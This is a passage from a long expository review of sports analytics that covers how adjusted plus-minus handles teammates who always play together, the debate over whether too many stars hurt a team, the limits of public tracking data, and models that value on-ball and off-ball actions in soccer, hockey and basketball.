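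The adjustment works if coaches vary their lineups enough. If a weak player sometimes plays without the four strong ones, the regression can use those stints to separate the weak player's effect from theirs.

### Two players who are always together

Suppose A and B play for the same team and always enter and leave the court together. With them on, the team outscores its opponents by 6 points per 48 minutes, the length of an NBA game. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there is no home advantage and everyone else is exactly average. Since *x*ᴬ and *x*ᴮ are equal in every stint, the data give the regression only one equation to satisfy:

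*β*ᴬ + *β*ᴮ = 6

If players A and B always play together and their combined value is 6, A could be worth 6 and B nothing, each could be worth 3, or A could be worth 10 and B −4. All these splits fit every stint equally well, and another ten seasons of the same pairing would not help to choose between them. Statisticians call this problem collinearity.

The estimates hardly improve if the pair separate briefly. Suppose B misses 12 minutes of the season through injury, and the team is outscored by 2 points while A plays those minutes. That is −8 per 48 minutes, so the regression rates A at −8 and B at +14. If a teammate of A had made one more three-point shot in that time, the team would have been 1 point ahead, and A would have been rated above B, at +4 to +2.

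Two batters who appear in the same lineup all season still bat separately, so each has his own record of several hundred plate appearances. In baseball, teammates' contributions are hardest to separate when a pitcher always works with the same catcher, since they share responsibility for every pitch.

Collinearity affects some invasion games more than others. Hockey teams change players frequently, but they often swap a whole line at once. Soccer is probably the worst affected, because teams make only a few substitutions and much of the team may play the whole match together. Goals are also so rare that most stints end with a margin of zero.

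### Ridge regression

Analysts commonly deal with collinearity by ridge regression. An ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that make the squared errors as small as possible. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large coefficients, and so minimises

Σ (*y*ᵢ − Σ *β*ⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ)² + *λ* Σ *β*ⱼ²

where the analyst chooses *λ*, the strength of the penalty. (The constant for home advantage is left out for simplicity.) Among all the ways to divide a given total between A and B, an equal split has the smallest sum of squares. If the pair play *n* equal stints together, each with a margin of 6, both players get

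*β*ᴬ = *β*ᴮ = 6*n* / (2*n* + *λ*)

With 20 stints and *λ* = 10, each rating is 2.4, and the ratings approach 3 as the number of stints grows. A single shot no longer changes them sharply, so they are much more useful for predicting results.

But the equal split comes entirely from the penalty. Ridge regression is equivalent to assuming, before looking at the data, that every player's effect is an independent draw from the same bell curve centred on zero. A larger *λ* makes the curve narrower, which amounts to assuming that players differ less. If A is a star and B contributes little, the method will still rate them equally, and a club that sets salaries by these ratings will overpay B. An analyst can centre the penalty on some other guess, such as a rating based on points and rebounds, but the division between A and B then depends on that guess.

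Analysts often choose *λ* by fitting the model to some matches and predicting others. This does not reveal a wrong split of value between A and B if they also play together in the matches set aside, because the predictions depend only on the two players' combined value.

The regression also assumes that each player has the same effect with any teammates, which leaves no room for coordination. An analyst can add a term for each pair, but a roster of 15 has 105 pairs, and for A and B there would be three unknowns and still only one equation. Adjusted plus-minus can therefore show that a lineup does well, but not whether its members are good individually or only good together. To find out, a coach would have to split them up, which coaches have little reason to do while the lineup is winning.

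### Do too many stars hurt a team?

If teammates depend on one another more in soccer and basketball than in baseball, whole-season results might show the difference. Swaab, Schaerer and colleagues (2014) tested for this in *The too-much-talent effect*. They predicted that stars would compete for status and so coordinate less well. Adding stars would then help a basketball or soccer team only up to a point before hurting it, but would never hurt a baseball team, because baseball requires less coordination.

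Their soccer sample had 415 observations of national teams in the 2010 and 2014 World Cup qualifiers. They measured talent as the share of a team's players under contract to the clubs with the highest revenues, and success by FIFA ranking points. They used 297 team-seasons for basketball and 300 for baseball. In both sports they measured talent as the share of players whose estimated contribution to wins was in the league's top third.

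They then fitted a curve with a squared term, which can rise and then fall. In basketball, the coefficients were 1.61 for talent and −1.83 for talent squared, so predicted success peaked when 44% of the roster was top talent. Without control variables, the peak was at 51%. The most star-heavy team in the data had 64% top talent. Its predicted total over an 82-game season was about six wins below the peak with the controls and two below without them. The soccer curve also turned down. In baseball, the squared term was not significant and the curve never turned down within the data.

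To test their explanation, Swaab and colleagues combined assists, shooting percentage and defensive rebounds into an index of coordination for basketball teams. Adding this index to the model weakened the coefficient on the squared term from −1.83 to −1.23. But a high shooting percentage may just mean that a team has good shooters, so this is weak evidence that coordination was responsible.

Critics focused on the downturn. A quadratic curve that flattens must eventually turn down, even if the data don't. In *Should this paper in Psychological Science be retracted?*, Gelman (2016) quotes an email from a reader, Jeremy Koster, who noticed that the average national team in the soccer sample had only 7% top talent, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Few teams could therefore have been near the supposed peak. Gelman concluded that the data were consistent with either a decline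 or no decline. In a reply that Gelman quotes, Swaab and colleagues conceded that the claim of harm "may not be as robust as we initially thought".

Gula, Vaci and Alexandrowicz (2021), in *Never too much*, rebuilt the basketball dataset and found that only 27 of the 297 team-seasons lay beyond the peak. They fitted two straight lines instead of a curve, one for teams with less talent and one for teams with more. If too many stars harmed a team, the second line would slope downward, but it was almost flat (0.09, *p* = 0.743). They then repeated the test on 1,417 team-seasons from 64 years of the NBA. Up to 45% top talent, ten more percentage points of stars went with a rise of about 7 points in winning percentage. Beyond that, winning percentage still rose, but by only about 3 points.

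*Never Too Much* (Long, Graf and Bilalić, 2024) examined 780 team-seasons from seven European club soccer leagues and found that success kept rising with the share of stars, with no sign even of diminishing returns. The correlation was as high as 0.88, but this is less impressive than it looks because the player ratings came from the same season's matches. Players on winning teams tend to get good ratings, so the ratings partly measure success itself. The basketball studies have a milder form of this problem.

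The evidence that too many stars hurt a team is poor, and the contrast with baseball is weaker than it appears. Without control variables, Swaab and colleagues estimated a squared term of −1.45 in basketball (standard error 0.61) and −0.49 in baseball (0.24), and the baseball estimate was also just significant. The difference of 0.96 has a standard error of about 0.66, so it could plausibly be due to chance. Winning percentages also vary about twice as much in basketball as in baseball, and the two curves bend by fairly similar amounts relative to that spread.

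Swaab and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred interdependence from the choice of sport rather than measuring it. Basketball and baseball differ in many other ways, including how much luck affects a season, so even a clear contrast between them could have had a cause other than interdependence.

### Winning together before

Mukherjee and colleagues tested a different consequence of interdependence, that teammates should do better if they have already won together. For every pair of players a team used in a match, they counted the earlier matches the two had won as teammates, then averaged the counts over all pairs. They then tested whether the difference between the two teams' averages predicted the margin, after allowing for individual skill and, except in the video game Dota 2, for which teams were playing.

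It did in all five games they studied. The units differ (points, goals, runs), so the coefficients are hard to compare, but the improvement in fit gives a rough comparison:

| Game | Matches | Variance explained, before and after adding shared wins | Winners correctly classified, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball (NBA) | 1,315 | 24.4% → 25.6% | 69% → 71% |
| Soccer (Premier League) | 380 | 28.4% → 31.0% | 73% → 76% |
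| Cricket (Indian Premier League) | 74 | 26.9% → 42.5% | 71% → 78% |
| Baseball (major leagues) | 2,422 | 6.4% → 10.5% | 59% → 65% |
| Dota 2 | 4,357 | 0.9% → 2.3% | 54% → 56% |

The gains from shared success were largest in cricket and baseball, the two striking games. This is not what we would expect if shared success helped by improving coordination, because it should then matter most in the sports that need the most coordination. The cricket figure comes from only 74 matches and may not mean much, but the baseball sample is large.

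Mukherjee and colleagues also looked at infielders, who have to coordinate more than most of their teammates. Shared wins among infielders had no significant effect in 2013 and only a weak one in 2012, so it is unlikely that the overall effect in baseball comes from coordination.

A more mundane explanation is possible. The measure covers the players who appeared in the match, and in baseball who appears depends partly on how the match is going. Managers usually bring in a specialist pitcher, the closer, to protect a lead late in the game. A long-serving closer has shared many wins with his teammates because he pitches mostly in matches his team wins. His appearance would then raise the team's shared success in matches it was already winning. Shared wins may also reflect skill that the controls miss, since good players win more and stay in the team longer.

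The table also shows that although baseball is the easiest of these sports in which to value a player's actions, single baseball matches are harder to predict than basketball or soccer matches. Knowing how much a double is worth isn't enough to predict who will hit one in a given match.

### Strategy and teamwork in baseball

Baseball is less simple than its 24 combinations of outs and occupied bases suggest. A pitcher who always throws fastballs is easier to hit, so the best pitch depends on what the batter expects. This makes pitch selection a strategic game, of the kind economists test for equilibrium play. Run expectancy averages over these choices, so it cannot predict what would happen if one side changed its habits.

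With a runner on first and one out, a successful steal of second raises run expectancy in Marchi's table from 0.512 to 0.673, while getting caught lowers it to 0.106. A team therefore gains on average if it succeeds more than about 72% of the time. In 2016, runners in that situation succeeded in 70.3% of 708 attempts. This was slightly below the break-even rate, but because some runners also reached third base, the average attempt still gained 0.007 runs.

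Stealing could still make a difference. Some of those attempts probably had good odds and others poor ones, so teams might have gained by dropping the poor ones. If runners tried to steal more often, pitchers would watch them more closely and the success rate would change. The table gives the break-even point for a fixed chance of success, but that chance depends on how opponents respond.

Fielders also have to coordinate. On a double play, the shortstop throws toward second base before the second baseman has arrived, trusting him to be there. The play depends on both players, so an analyst who wants to rate them separately faces the same problem as with A and B. Baseball analysts can postpone solving it because they can learn a lot about batters without doing so.

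Cricket is a striking game like baseball, but two batters are in at once and have to agree on every run, since both must reach the opposite end. Mukherjee and colleagues list it with soccer and basketball among the sports whose players depend more on one another. The usual classification of sports is therefore a poor guide to how much players rely on their teammates.

### American football

American football has only one of the two properties that baseball combines. Play stops after every down, and the next one starts from a known yard line with a known number of yards to gain. There are many more such states than in baseball, but they recur often enough for analysts to estimate the expected points from each. They can then value a play by the change in expected points, much as they value a double in baseball.

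Within each play, though, all 22 players act at once and depend heavily on one another. Suppose a quarterback completes a pass that adds 1.5 expected points. He had time to throw because five linemen blocked, and the receiver was open because another receiver drew a defender away. The analyst knows what the play was worth but not how to divide the 1.5 points among the players. Adjusted plus-minus doesn't help much, because the five linemen tend to play almost every down together.

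There is little evidence on how star players affect results in American football. CCL Innovation's *A Passion for Football* reports that NFL teams with more stars won fewer games in 2021, but one season of a 32-team league is too little data to separate any effect of stars from luck, injuries and the salary cap.

Episodic play and weak interdependence help analysts in different ways. Episodes with recurring states let them value a situation, while weak interdependence lets them assign credit to individual players for changing it. A sport can have weak interdependence without episodic play. Cross-country runners race continuously, but a team's score is the sum of its best runners' finishing places, so each runner's contribution is clear. Baseball has both properties largely because its rules make batters take turns.

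Invasion games also contain some separate episodes. Basketball teams alternate possessions, hockey restarts with face-offs, and a soccer corner kick begins with the ball in a fixed place and the players in positions they have often rehearsed. Analysts can compare hundreds of corners in a way they cannot compare open play. But when a defender scores with a header from a corner, analysts still have to decide how much credit to give the teammate who blocked the opposing marker.

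## What match data exist and who can use them

The top leagues in soccer, ice hockey and basketball all track their players, but free data cover only about 20 full soccer matches in which cameras or sensors observed every player. Even the best tracking data omit information that a study of coordination would need.

### How tracking works

Automatic tracking replaced notes taken by people, who miss many events. Gudmundsson and Horton cite an experiment in which expert observers recalled as few as 42% of a match's significant events.

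Optical systems use cameras fixed around the playing area. Software finds the players in each image, joins each player's positions across images into a track, and uses the pitch markings to convert image positions into pitch positions. It then has to identify the player on each track, often from the shirt number. Wearable systems instead put satellite receivers or radio tags in the players' clothing, and sometimes in the ball or puck. Each device identifies its wearer automatically, but only players who wear one appear in the data.

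Broadcast tracking applies the optical method to television footage. It needs no equipment in the stadium, but the camera follows the ball, so some players are out of view. *SoccerTrack v2* (Scott, Uchida and colleagues, 2025) reports that on average only 9 to 12 of the 22 players are visible in *FOOTPASS* (2025), a dataset of 54 broadcast matches. A model has to estimate where the others are.

Soccer tracking systems typically record positions 25 or 30 times a second. The chips that NFL players wear do so ten times a second, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Sports Generate More Data Than Ever* (2026). At 25 frames a second, a 90-minute soccer match has 135,000 frames. Each frame records the positions of 22 players and the ball, so a match produces about 3.1 million positions, and a 380-match season would produce about 1.2 billion.

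The data contain less information than these totals suggest. A player running at 5 metres a second moves only 20 centimetres between frames, so each position is nearly a copy of the one before. All three million positions also come from a single match.

### How large the errors are

Scott and colleagues' own release covers ten university matches, with positions from a commercial provider, and its errors are unusually well documented. The positions lie on a grid with steps of 1.05 metres along the pitch and 0.68 metres across it. At 25 frames a second, a player who moves one step along the pitch between two frames seems to run at about 26 metres a second, more than twice as fast as any sprinter. To reduce this error, Scott and colleagues measure speeds over windows of about 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. The reference points they used to match the picture to the pitch agree only to within 2 or 3 metres,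 and they say the data cannot support claims finer than a few metres. That is too coarse to determine whether a passing lane was open, because a defender one metre nearer may be able to block the pass.

Professional systems may well be more accurate, but users often cannot check this. *Blame is easier than praise* (2026), a study of defending that uses tracking data from two German leagues and a World Cup, notes that nobody had previously validated the systems it relied on. It also had to drop 16 matches from the women's Bundesliga, about one in eight, because of data quality problems.

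Tracking players' identities is harder for software than locating the players. Scott and colleagues ran an automatic tracker, built mostly from published components, on their matches. It averaged 31 out of 100 over the first 30 seconds of each half, but only 12 over whole halves, on a measure that requires the right position, role, team and shirt number. In one half it produced 345 tracks for 23 players, and it often reused a track for a different player. An analyst using these tracks could attribute the striker's decoy run to another player.

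Tracking the ball introduces further errors because it is small, fast and often in the air. *Synchronization of passes in event and spatiotemporal soccer data* notes that older camera systems sometimes put the ball in the wrong place. SoccerTrack v2 records the ball's path as straight lines between anchor points, most of which come from the event log, rather than measuring its position in every frame.

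This can make a model seem more accurate than it is. Scott and colleagues trained a model to find passes, shots and other actions to within half a second. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 1, was 0.222 with player positions alone and 0.599 with the ball's position added. They caution that the ball's path may have revealed some of the logged events, because the ball changes direction when they happen.

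Combining event and tracking data adds another source of error. *Space evaluation at the starting point of soccer transitions* (2025) used events from one company and tracking from another, and their timestamps disagreed. The researchers matched the two datasets with an algorithm and dropped the events it could not match. If matching fails more often when players are crowded together, dropping those events removes some of the moments that matter most for coordination.

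### What tracking leaves out

Most systems reduce a player to a single point, the centre of mass. That point does not show which way a midfielder was looking or whether a winger was pointing at the space ahead. It also doesn't reliably show who won a tackle. When the data included the ball, Scott and colleagues' model reached a precision of 0.85 on passes but only 0.12 on successful tackles.

Some leagues now record more than a single point for each player's location. Ron Yurko, who directs Carnegie Mellon's sports analytics center, told the university that baseball and basketball collect "pose skeletal data", the three-dimensional positions of joints such as elbows and shoulders. These data give a rough idea of what a player could see, but not of what the player noticed.

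No amount of pose data would reveal speech, instructions or intentions. AWS's *Reading the defense* explains that analysts of American football have had to guess who was supposed to cover whom from the players' movements in replays. AWS, which supplies the NFL's technology, now uses a model to estimate these assignments, but the model also infers them from movement. A defender who ignores a decoy run may be following the coach's plan or may not have seen the run, and the tracking data can look the same in both cases.

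### What outsiders can get

Leagues and clubs pay for tracking data and keep most of it private. Radke and Tilbury explain that bargaining agreements typically limit access to a few parties, such as teams, broadcasters and gambling companies. Wen, Wang and Wang (2026), in *TacSIm*, call the raw data of the top soccer leagues "commercially restricted and inaccessible". They instead reconstructed positions from television footage of 140 Premier League matches, cut into clips that average five seconds.

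Outside researchers depend on a few open releases. *An integrated dataset of spatiotemporal and event data in elite soccer* (Bassek, Rein and colleagues, 2025) covers seven German professional matches. The soccer data companies PFF FC, SkillCorner and Metrica Sports give away samples. The NFL releases data through an annual contest, the Big Data Bowl, and the hockey data company Stathletes supplies data for another contest, the Big Data Cup. The available basketball data come from SportVU, a camera system that the NBA used in the mid-2010s. The league stopped publishing these data during the 2015–16 season, and researchers have used copies ever since.

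| Release | Matches or sequences | Frames a second | Access in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball: NBA SportVU logs | More than 600 games, 2015–16 | 25 | Unofficial copies online, no formal licence |
| American football: Big Data Bowl | Selected plays, different each year | 10 | Free on the contest site Kaggle, under contest rules |
| Soccer: PFF FC | 64 matches, 2022 men's World Cup | About 30 | Free from the company |
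| Soccer: SkillCorner | 20 matches, Australian A-League, 2024/25 | 10 | Free download |
| Soccer: Scott and colleagues | 10 university matches | 25 | Free after accepting terms, commercial use allowed |
| Soccer: Bassek and colleagues | 7 matches, top two German divisions | 25 | Free download, no video |
| Soccer: Metrica Sports | 3 anonymised matches | 25 | Free download |
| Ice hockey: Stathletes | 81 shot sequences, one goalie | 60 | Free download |

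The five soccer releases contain 104 matches, a little over a quarter of one Premier League season. In 84 of them, from PFF FC and SkillCorner, the positions come from broadcast video, and those of off-screen players are estimated. That leaves 20 matches without such estimates, half of them between university amateurs.

The hockey release can't be used to study coordination between skaters because it tracks only the puck and 19 of the goalie's joints, from the start of a pass until the goalie stands up after the shot. Data from earlier contests covered more of the game. One contest included a tracking sample from a 2022 women's tournament, according to the Statistical Society of Canada. The Rotman School of Management's *2024 Big Data Cup* describes event data from women's international matches, which entrants could use only for research. Many of Radke and Orchard's best examples come from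 hockey, including the problem of choosing lines, but outsiders have very little hockey data to work with.

Baseball data are far more open. Major League Baseball publishes Statcast measurements of every pitch, roughly 700,000 a season, on its Baseball Savant site. They include the pitch's speed, spin and location, and the speed and angle of the ball off the bat. The league does not publish the frame-by-frame positions of fielders or the pose data.

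Summary data are more useful in baseball than in soccer. To value a batter, an analyst needs one line per pitch and the situation before and after it. Soccer's equivalent, the event log, leaves out a striker's run off the ball. Outsiders can therefore do much of baseball's central analysis with public data, but the soccer data that show coordination are withheld.

### How data can be both plentiful and scarce

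Radke and Orchard say that many sports datasets are free to download, and their footnote links to a Kaggle search for "sports". Their remark therefore covers any table about any sport, including league standings and shot lists. Radke and Tilbury later say that public access remains limited, but they are referring only to tracking data, so both statements can be true.

Pappalardo, Cintia and colleagues (2019), in *A public data set of spatio-temporal match events in soccer competitions*, released a season of event data from seven competitions, with 3.25 million events from 1,941 matches. That is nearly 19 times as many matches as in the five tracking releases combined. Radke and Tilbury say that most research on AI and sport uses event data because more of it is available.

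Radke and Orchard's premise needs the scarcer kind, since the interaction they want to study is mostly missing from event data.

### The NFL's agreement with Carnegie Mellon

Leagues can also share data privately with researchers they choose. In November 2026, Carnegie Mellon University announced that its researchers had received official film and on-field data from the NFL (*CMU Researchers Teach Football to AI Models*). The university expects the work to improve how coaches, players and fans annotate and analyse games.

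*How massive amounts of NFL footage are helping Carnegie Mellon researchers teach* (Jad, 2026) reports that Yurko and his colleague Chenyan Xiong are labelling this "exclusive" film to train AI models. They aim to build a searchable archive of plays and a tool that speeds up the league's film study. Film shows much that tracking data omit, such as which way players are facing and how they use their hands.

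The agreement gives these researchers far better material than a contest would. It does little for other groups, who cannot repeat the work on the same plays while the film stays exclusive. The research also pursues the league's aims. A tool that finds every play of a certain type would save coaches time, but researchers could build one without explaining how the players coordinated.

### Replication and claims about coordination

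Researchers who obtain private data often get only a little. *Characterizing the spatial structures of competing football teams* analyses twelve matches of one national team, using position data from the company Tracab. The matches come from three tournaments between Euro 2016 and Euro 2020, and a national squad changes a good deal in that time. The study describes its data as unique, which means other researchers cannot easily check the findings.

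Free event data are easier to check but often old. *Identification and Optimization of High-Performance Passing Networks in Football* (2025) studies Barcelona's passing in 2017/18. *When, where, and for whom do errors compound?*, published in October 2026, uses 330 matches, none later than the 2020/21 season and some from 2003/04. Its sample includes matches from four seasons of Spain's La Liga, which had 1,520 matches in total, so the company that released the data evidently chose which matches to give away. A finding about how errors spread through a team might hold only for the clubs it chose.

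Open samples can also change. In 2024, SkillCorner's public repository held nine matches between the champions and runners-up of five European leagues. It now holds the Australian matches, so a link in an older paper may lead to different data from what the paper used.

Small samples are a particular problem for studying coordination, because the effects involve particular pairs or groups of players. Suppose two attackers use a decoy run five times a match, and it raises the chance of completing the next pass from 50% to 60%. Seven matches would contain 35 such passes. Compared with 35 passes without the run, the expected gain is 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 12, so chance could easily hide it. Over a 38-match season, the standard error falls to about 5, just small enough to detect the effect. Bassek and colleagues' seven matches are even less informative, because they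 come from two divisions and no pair of teammates could have played in all of them. *FOOTPASS* reports that Bassek and colleagues themselves consider seven matches too few for robust conclusions.

Broadcast tracking covers more matches, but its estimates can make players look more coordinated than they were. It mostly has to estimate the positions of players far from the ball, so this affects data on off-ball movement. Wen and colleagues estimate missing players' positions with a model trained on the Alfheim dataset, which covers three matches where only the home team wore sensors. They also penalise the model for estimates that break up the formation. If a researcher used these estimates and found that Premier League teams keep their shape well, the finding would partly reflect that penalty.

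Researchers could find out how much this matters by cropping Scott and colleagues' full-pitch video to what a television camera would have shown, estimating where the hidden players were, and comparing the estimates with the recorded positions. Scott and colleagues suggest comparing cropped and full views but leave it to future work.

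## Estimating the value of players' actions from match data

Soccer and hockey analysts can value an action much as baseball analysts value a double, but they use fitted models instead of the 24-state table. The models differ mainly in which actions they cover and how much they account for the other players.

### Expected goals

Expected goals (xG) is the estimated probability that a shot becomes a goal. A basic model needs only event data. Radke and Tilbury fitted one to their simulated matches by logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, using each shot's distance from goal and its angle:

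P(goal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁ × distance + *b*₂ × angle))

The regression finds the three *b* values that best fit the recorded goals and misses. Analysts then compare the estimates with results to rate shooters and goalkeepers. A striker who scores 10 goals from shots with a total xG of 7 has either finished better than average or been lucky.

xG is less noisy than a count of goals because shots are far more common than goals. But shots are still a small part of play. The 633 Premier League matches used in *A framework for the fine-grained evaluation of the instantaneous expected value* (Fernández, Bornn and Cervone, 2020) averaged about 22 shots and more than 1,400 actions on the ball each. In the attack from the first section, xG would assign a value to the final shot but not to the midfielder's pass, the winger's cross or the striker's decoy run.

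### Valuing the change

To value passes and dribbles as well, analysts estimate the chance of a goal before and after each action. *Actions Speak Louder Than Goals* (2018) does this for every type of action on the ball, with a method called VAEP (Valuing Actions by Estimating Probabilities):

value of action = change in chance of scoring soon − change in chance of conceding soon

A pass that raises the chance of scoring from 2% to 4% and lowers the chance of conceding from 1% to 0.5% is worth 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.025 goals. In the same framework, expected goals is the value of the situation just before a shot.

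VAEP describes a situation by the most recent events and where they happened, so it leaves out players who have not touched the ball. Tuyls and colleagues point out that the same pass can be excellent or poor depending on where the other players are.

### The hockey Markov game

Van Roy, Robberechts and colleagues (2023) describe Markov models as a key tool for analysing sports data. In one of the most detailed examples, *Apples-to-Apples*, Schulte, Zhao and colleagues (2017) modelled ice hockey using 3.3 million events from 1,140 National Hockey League games in 2015–16.

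A state in their model consists of the goal difference, whether either team has an extra skater, and the period, which gives 204 states. An action consists of its type (such as a pass, a check or a shot), the region of the rink and whether the home or away team performed it, which gives 126 actions. To estimate how play develops, they counted how often each state and action followed each other state and action:

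*P*(*s*′, *a*′ | *s*, *a*) = *n*(*s*, *a*, *s*′, *a*′) / *n*(*s*, *a*)

Over 600 million such sequences are possible, but only 112,590 occurred.

The chance that the home team scores next then comes from looking further and further ahead. With no steps left, the chance is 1 if the action is a home goal and 0 otherwise. For any action other than a goal, the chance of scoring within *l* + 1 steps is

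*P*ₗ₊₁(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′, *a*′ | *s*, *a*) *P*ₗ(*s*′, *a*′)

Looking more than 14 steps ahead changed no estimate by more than 1%. Schulte and colleagues then divided the home team's chance of scoring by the chance that either team scores, since some sequences end without a goal. An action's impact is the change in the resulting percentage.

In their example, the score is level in overtime, and the home team has a 73% chance of scoring next as one of its players carries the puck forward. The chance falls to 71% when the player passes, rises to 76% when a teammate receives the puck, and reaches 86% when the home team shoots. The passer therefore gets −2 points, the receiver +5 and the shooter +10. The pass probably loses value because it might still fail, and the receiver gets all the benefit of its success. If the log recorded a completed pass as one event, the passer would get +3, so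 the credit each teammate gets here depends on how the data company records a pass.

The agents in this game are a generic home team and a generic away team. Other players affect the values only through the number of skaters and what teams usually did next. A pass toward an unmarked forward is therefore worth as much as a pass into a crowd from the same region, at least until the next event. Neither team looks for a good strategy. In *What is the Value of an Action in Ice Hockey?*, which presents an earlier hockey model, Schulte, Zhao and Routley explain that they wanted to learn how teams actually play, whereas most work on Markov games tries to compute the best strategies.

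Players' total impact in that earlier model was fairly stable from one season to the next, with a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.345 for plus-minus. But the correlation was much weaker when the researchers divided the totals by games, minutes or actions, so much of the stability probably comes from coaches giving the same players plenty of ice time each season.

In *What is the value of an action in ice hockey?*, their slides on a later version that uses a neural network, Liu and Schulte say that there is no ground truth for ranking players, so they compare their ratings with goals, assists and salaries. Agreement with these measures is reassuring, but a club would learn nothing new from a rating that matched them perfectly.

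### Expected possession value and pitch control

Tracking data let analysts include the positions of teammates and opponents when valuing actions. Expected possession value (EPV) is the expected result of a possession given everything the tracking data show at that moment. Cervone, D'Amour and colleagues (2014) estimated it for basketball in *A Multiresolution Stochastic Process Model for Predicting Basketball Possession Outcomes*. Fernández and colleagues developed a soccer version, in which the result is +1 if the team in possession scores within 15 seconds, −1 if it concedes and 0 otherwise.

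The player on the ball can pass, dribble or shoot, so

EPV = Σ *P*(action) × expected result of action

Fernández and colleagues estimate each part of expected possession value (EPV) with a separate model. For passes, they estimate the chance that the player aims at each location on the pitch, the chance that the pass succeeds, and the expected result if it succeeds or fails. The probabilities of choosing each action come from past matches and represent an average policy, so EPV is the value of a situation if the players then act as players usually do.

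One input is pitch control, the probability that a player or team would gain possession if the ball moved to a given location. According to Radke and Tilbury, it develops an older method that assigned each point on the pitch to the nearest player. Pitch control also accounts for how fast the players are already moving, how long the ball takes to arrive and how long a player needs to control it. An analyst can use it to see that a sprinting winger will reach a space before a defender who is closer but facing the wrong way. EPV adds an estimate of how useful the ball would be at that location, which pitch control does not measure.

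Fernández, who worked at FC Barcelona, and his colleagues used these estimates to build a display for coaches. In one situation, the EPV is 0.032 and the best available pass would raise it to 0.112. A coach could use the display to show a player who tends to shoot from there that a pass would have been better.

The 0.112 is a counterfactual, though, and harder to check than the 0.032. The estimates are well calibrated, meaning that among situations with similar predictions, the average result was close to the prediction. But this tests only the passes players chose, and the model also estimates the values of passes to other places. If players pass into a crowded penalty area only when they have seen a teammate about to break free, the model may overrate the same pass when no teammate is about to.

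More recent work uses EPV to value defending. *Better Prevent than Tackle* (2025) splits EPV by action and outcome in a similar way and estimates the parts with graph neural networks, which represent players as points and the relationships between them as links.

### One pass, worked through

Suppose the midfielder from the first section is too far out to shoot and is about to pass to the winger. The striker has already drawn the defender out of the passing lane. Each value in this example is the chance of scoring within 15 seconds minus the chance of conceding, and all the numbers are invented.

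| Option | Chance of choosing it | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Value if it fails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass to the winger | 50% | 70% | 0.050 | −0.010 | 0.032 |
| Dribble | 50% | 90% | 0.020 | −0.020 | 0.016 |

The expected value of the pass is 0.7 × 0.050 + 0.3 × (−0.010) = 0.032. The EPV before the midfielder acts is 0.5 × 0.032 + 0.5 × 0.016 = 0.024.

If the pass succeeds, the EPV rises to 0.050, a gain of 0.026. Choosing the pass adds 0.008 (0.032 − 0.024) and completing it adds 0.018 (0.050 − 0.032). If an opponent intercepts the pass, the choice still adds 0.008, but the failure subtracts 0.042, for a total of −0.034. This partly separates decisions from execution, although the 0.018 may depend as much on the winger's first touch as on the midfielder's aim.

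Before the striker's run, the defender was still in the lane and the pass would have succeeded only 30% of the time, so it was worth 0.3 × 0.050 + 0.7 × (−0.010) = 0.008. With the same choice probabilities, the EPV was 0.5 × 0.008 + 0.5 × 0.016 = 0.012. The run and the defender's response therefore doubled the EPV before anyone passed.

An analyst who tracks EPV continuously will see that gain, which valuing only the pass would miss, but still has to decide who earned it. The tracking data are the same whether or not the striker's run caused the defender to move. The run was worth 0.012 if the defender would otherwise have held position, and nothing if the defender was about to leave the lane anyway.

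### Valuing players away from the ball

Nakahara, Tsutsui and colleagues (2023) tried to value movement directly in *Action valuation of on- and off-ball soccer players*. They used tracking and event data from 54 matches in the 2019 season of the J1 League, Japan's top division, and modelled the attacking team's ten outfield players as separate agents. Each agent has 14 possible actions, including moving in one of eight directions, passing and shooting.

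The model estimates a Q-value, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which is the total reward a player can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. The reward comes at the end of an attack. It is 1 for a goal or, if there is no goal, the estimated chance of scoring from the ball's final position, and the team loses 1 if the opponents score immediately afterwards. Training moves each *Q*(*s*, *a*) closer to

*r* + *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

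where *r* is the reward and *a*′ is the action the player actually took next. Value therefore spreads backwards from the end of the attack to the movements that preceded it.

Because most possible actions are missing from the data, Nakahara and colleagues also trained the model to give higher values to the actions players took. They assume that professionals choose better than at random. This assumption seems safe on average, but it affects the results considerably. In one example, the model gave a pass a higher value than all the alternatives, but without the extra training its values were spread out close to zero. They acknowledge that they cannot determine from the data which version is better in practice.

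Nakahara and colleagues then rated 14 players from one club, Yokohama F. Marinos. The ratings had a correlation of −0.761 with goals scored that season and −0.218 with experts' match ratings. The highest-rated player was a defender who made the second-most passes in the league. They suggest that the method detects indirect contributions that goals miss. But the average value was about 17 times as high for players on the ball as for players off it, so the method may favour players who have the ball often. There are no true values to check the ratings against, so either explanation is possible.

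### All 22 players

Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to both teams in *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*. They trained on 50 J1 League matches from 2023, tuned on five others and tested on 40 from 2024. The 95 matches yielded 10,308 possessions totalling about 43 hours, which they divided into 0.1-second steps.

A player's options depend on their role. The player on the ball can pass, play a through pass, cross, shoot or dribble. The other attackers can move in one of eight directions or stand still. Defenders can do the same or take a defensive action such as a tackle.

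The state description comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Expandable Decision-Making States for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in Soccer Tactical Analysis* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2025). They designed it with feedback from a coach, replacing raw positions and velocities with quantities that matter in soccer, such as how quickly an opponent could reach a player or block a passing lane.

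As a baseline, Ide and colleagues trained an independent-agent model like Nakahara's. The state includes the other players, but each player's value equation treats them as part of the environment, with no term for what they are trying to do or how they would respond if that player acted differently.

**The equilibrium idea.** The new formulation starts from a Markov perfect equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium that holds from every state and in which each player's policy depends only on the current state. If *V*ᵢ is player *i*'s expected total reward, π\* the equilibrium policies and π\*₋ᵢ those of everyone except *i*, then

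*V*ᵢ(*s*; π\*) ≥ *V*ᵢ(*s*; πᵢ′, π\*₋ᵢ)

for every player, every state and every alternative policy πᵢ′. A striker's run, for example, would have to be the best response to what the defenders do, and the defenders' movements the best response to the run.

**Successor features.** Instead of estimating one number per action, the model estimates how much of three things will follow from it. For attackers, these are:

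- the value of the player's own shots, according to an EPV grid;
- a measure of the danger from losing the ball outside the attacking third without having shot;
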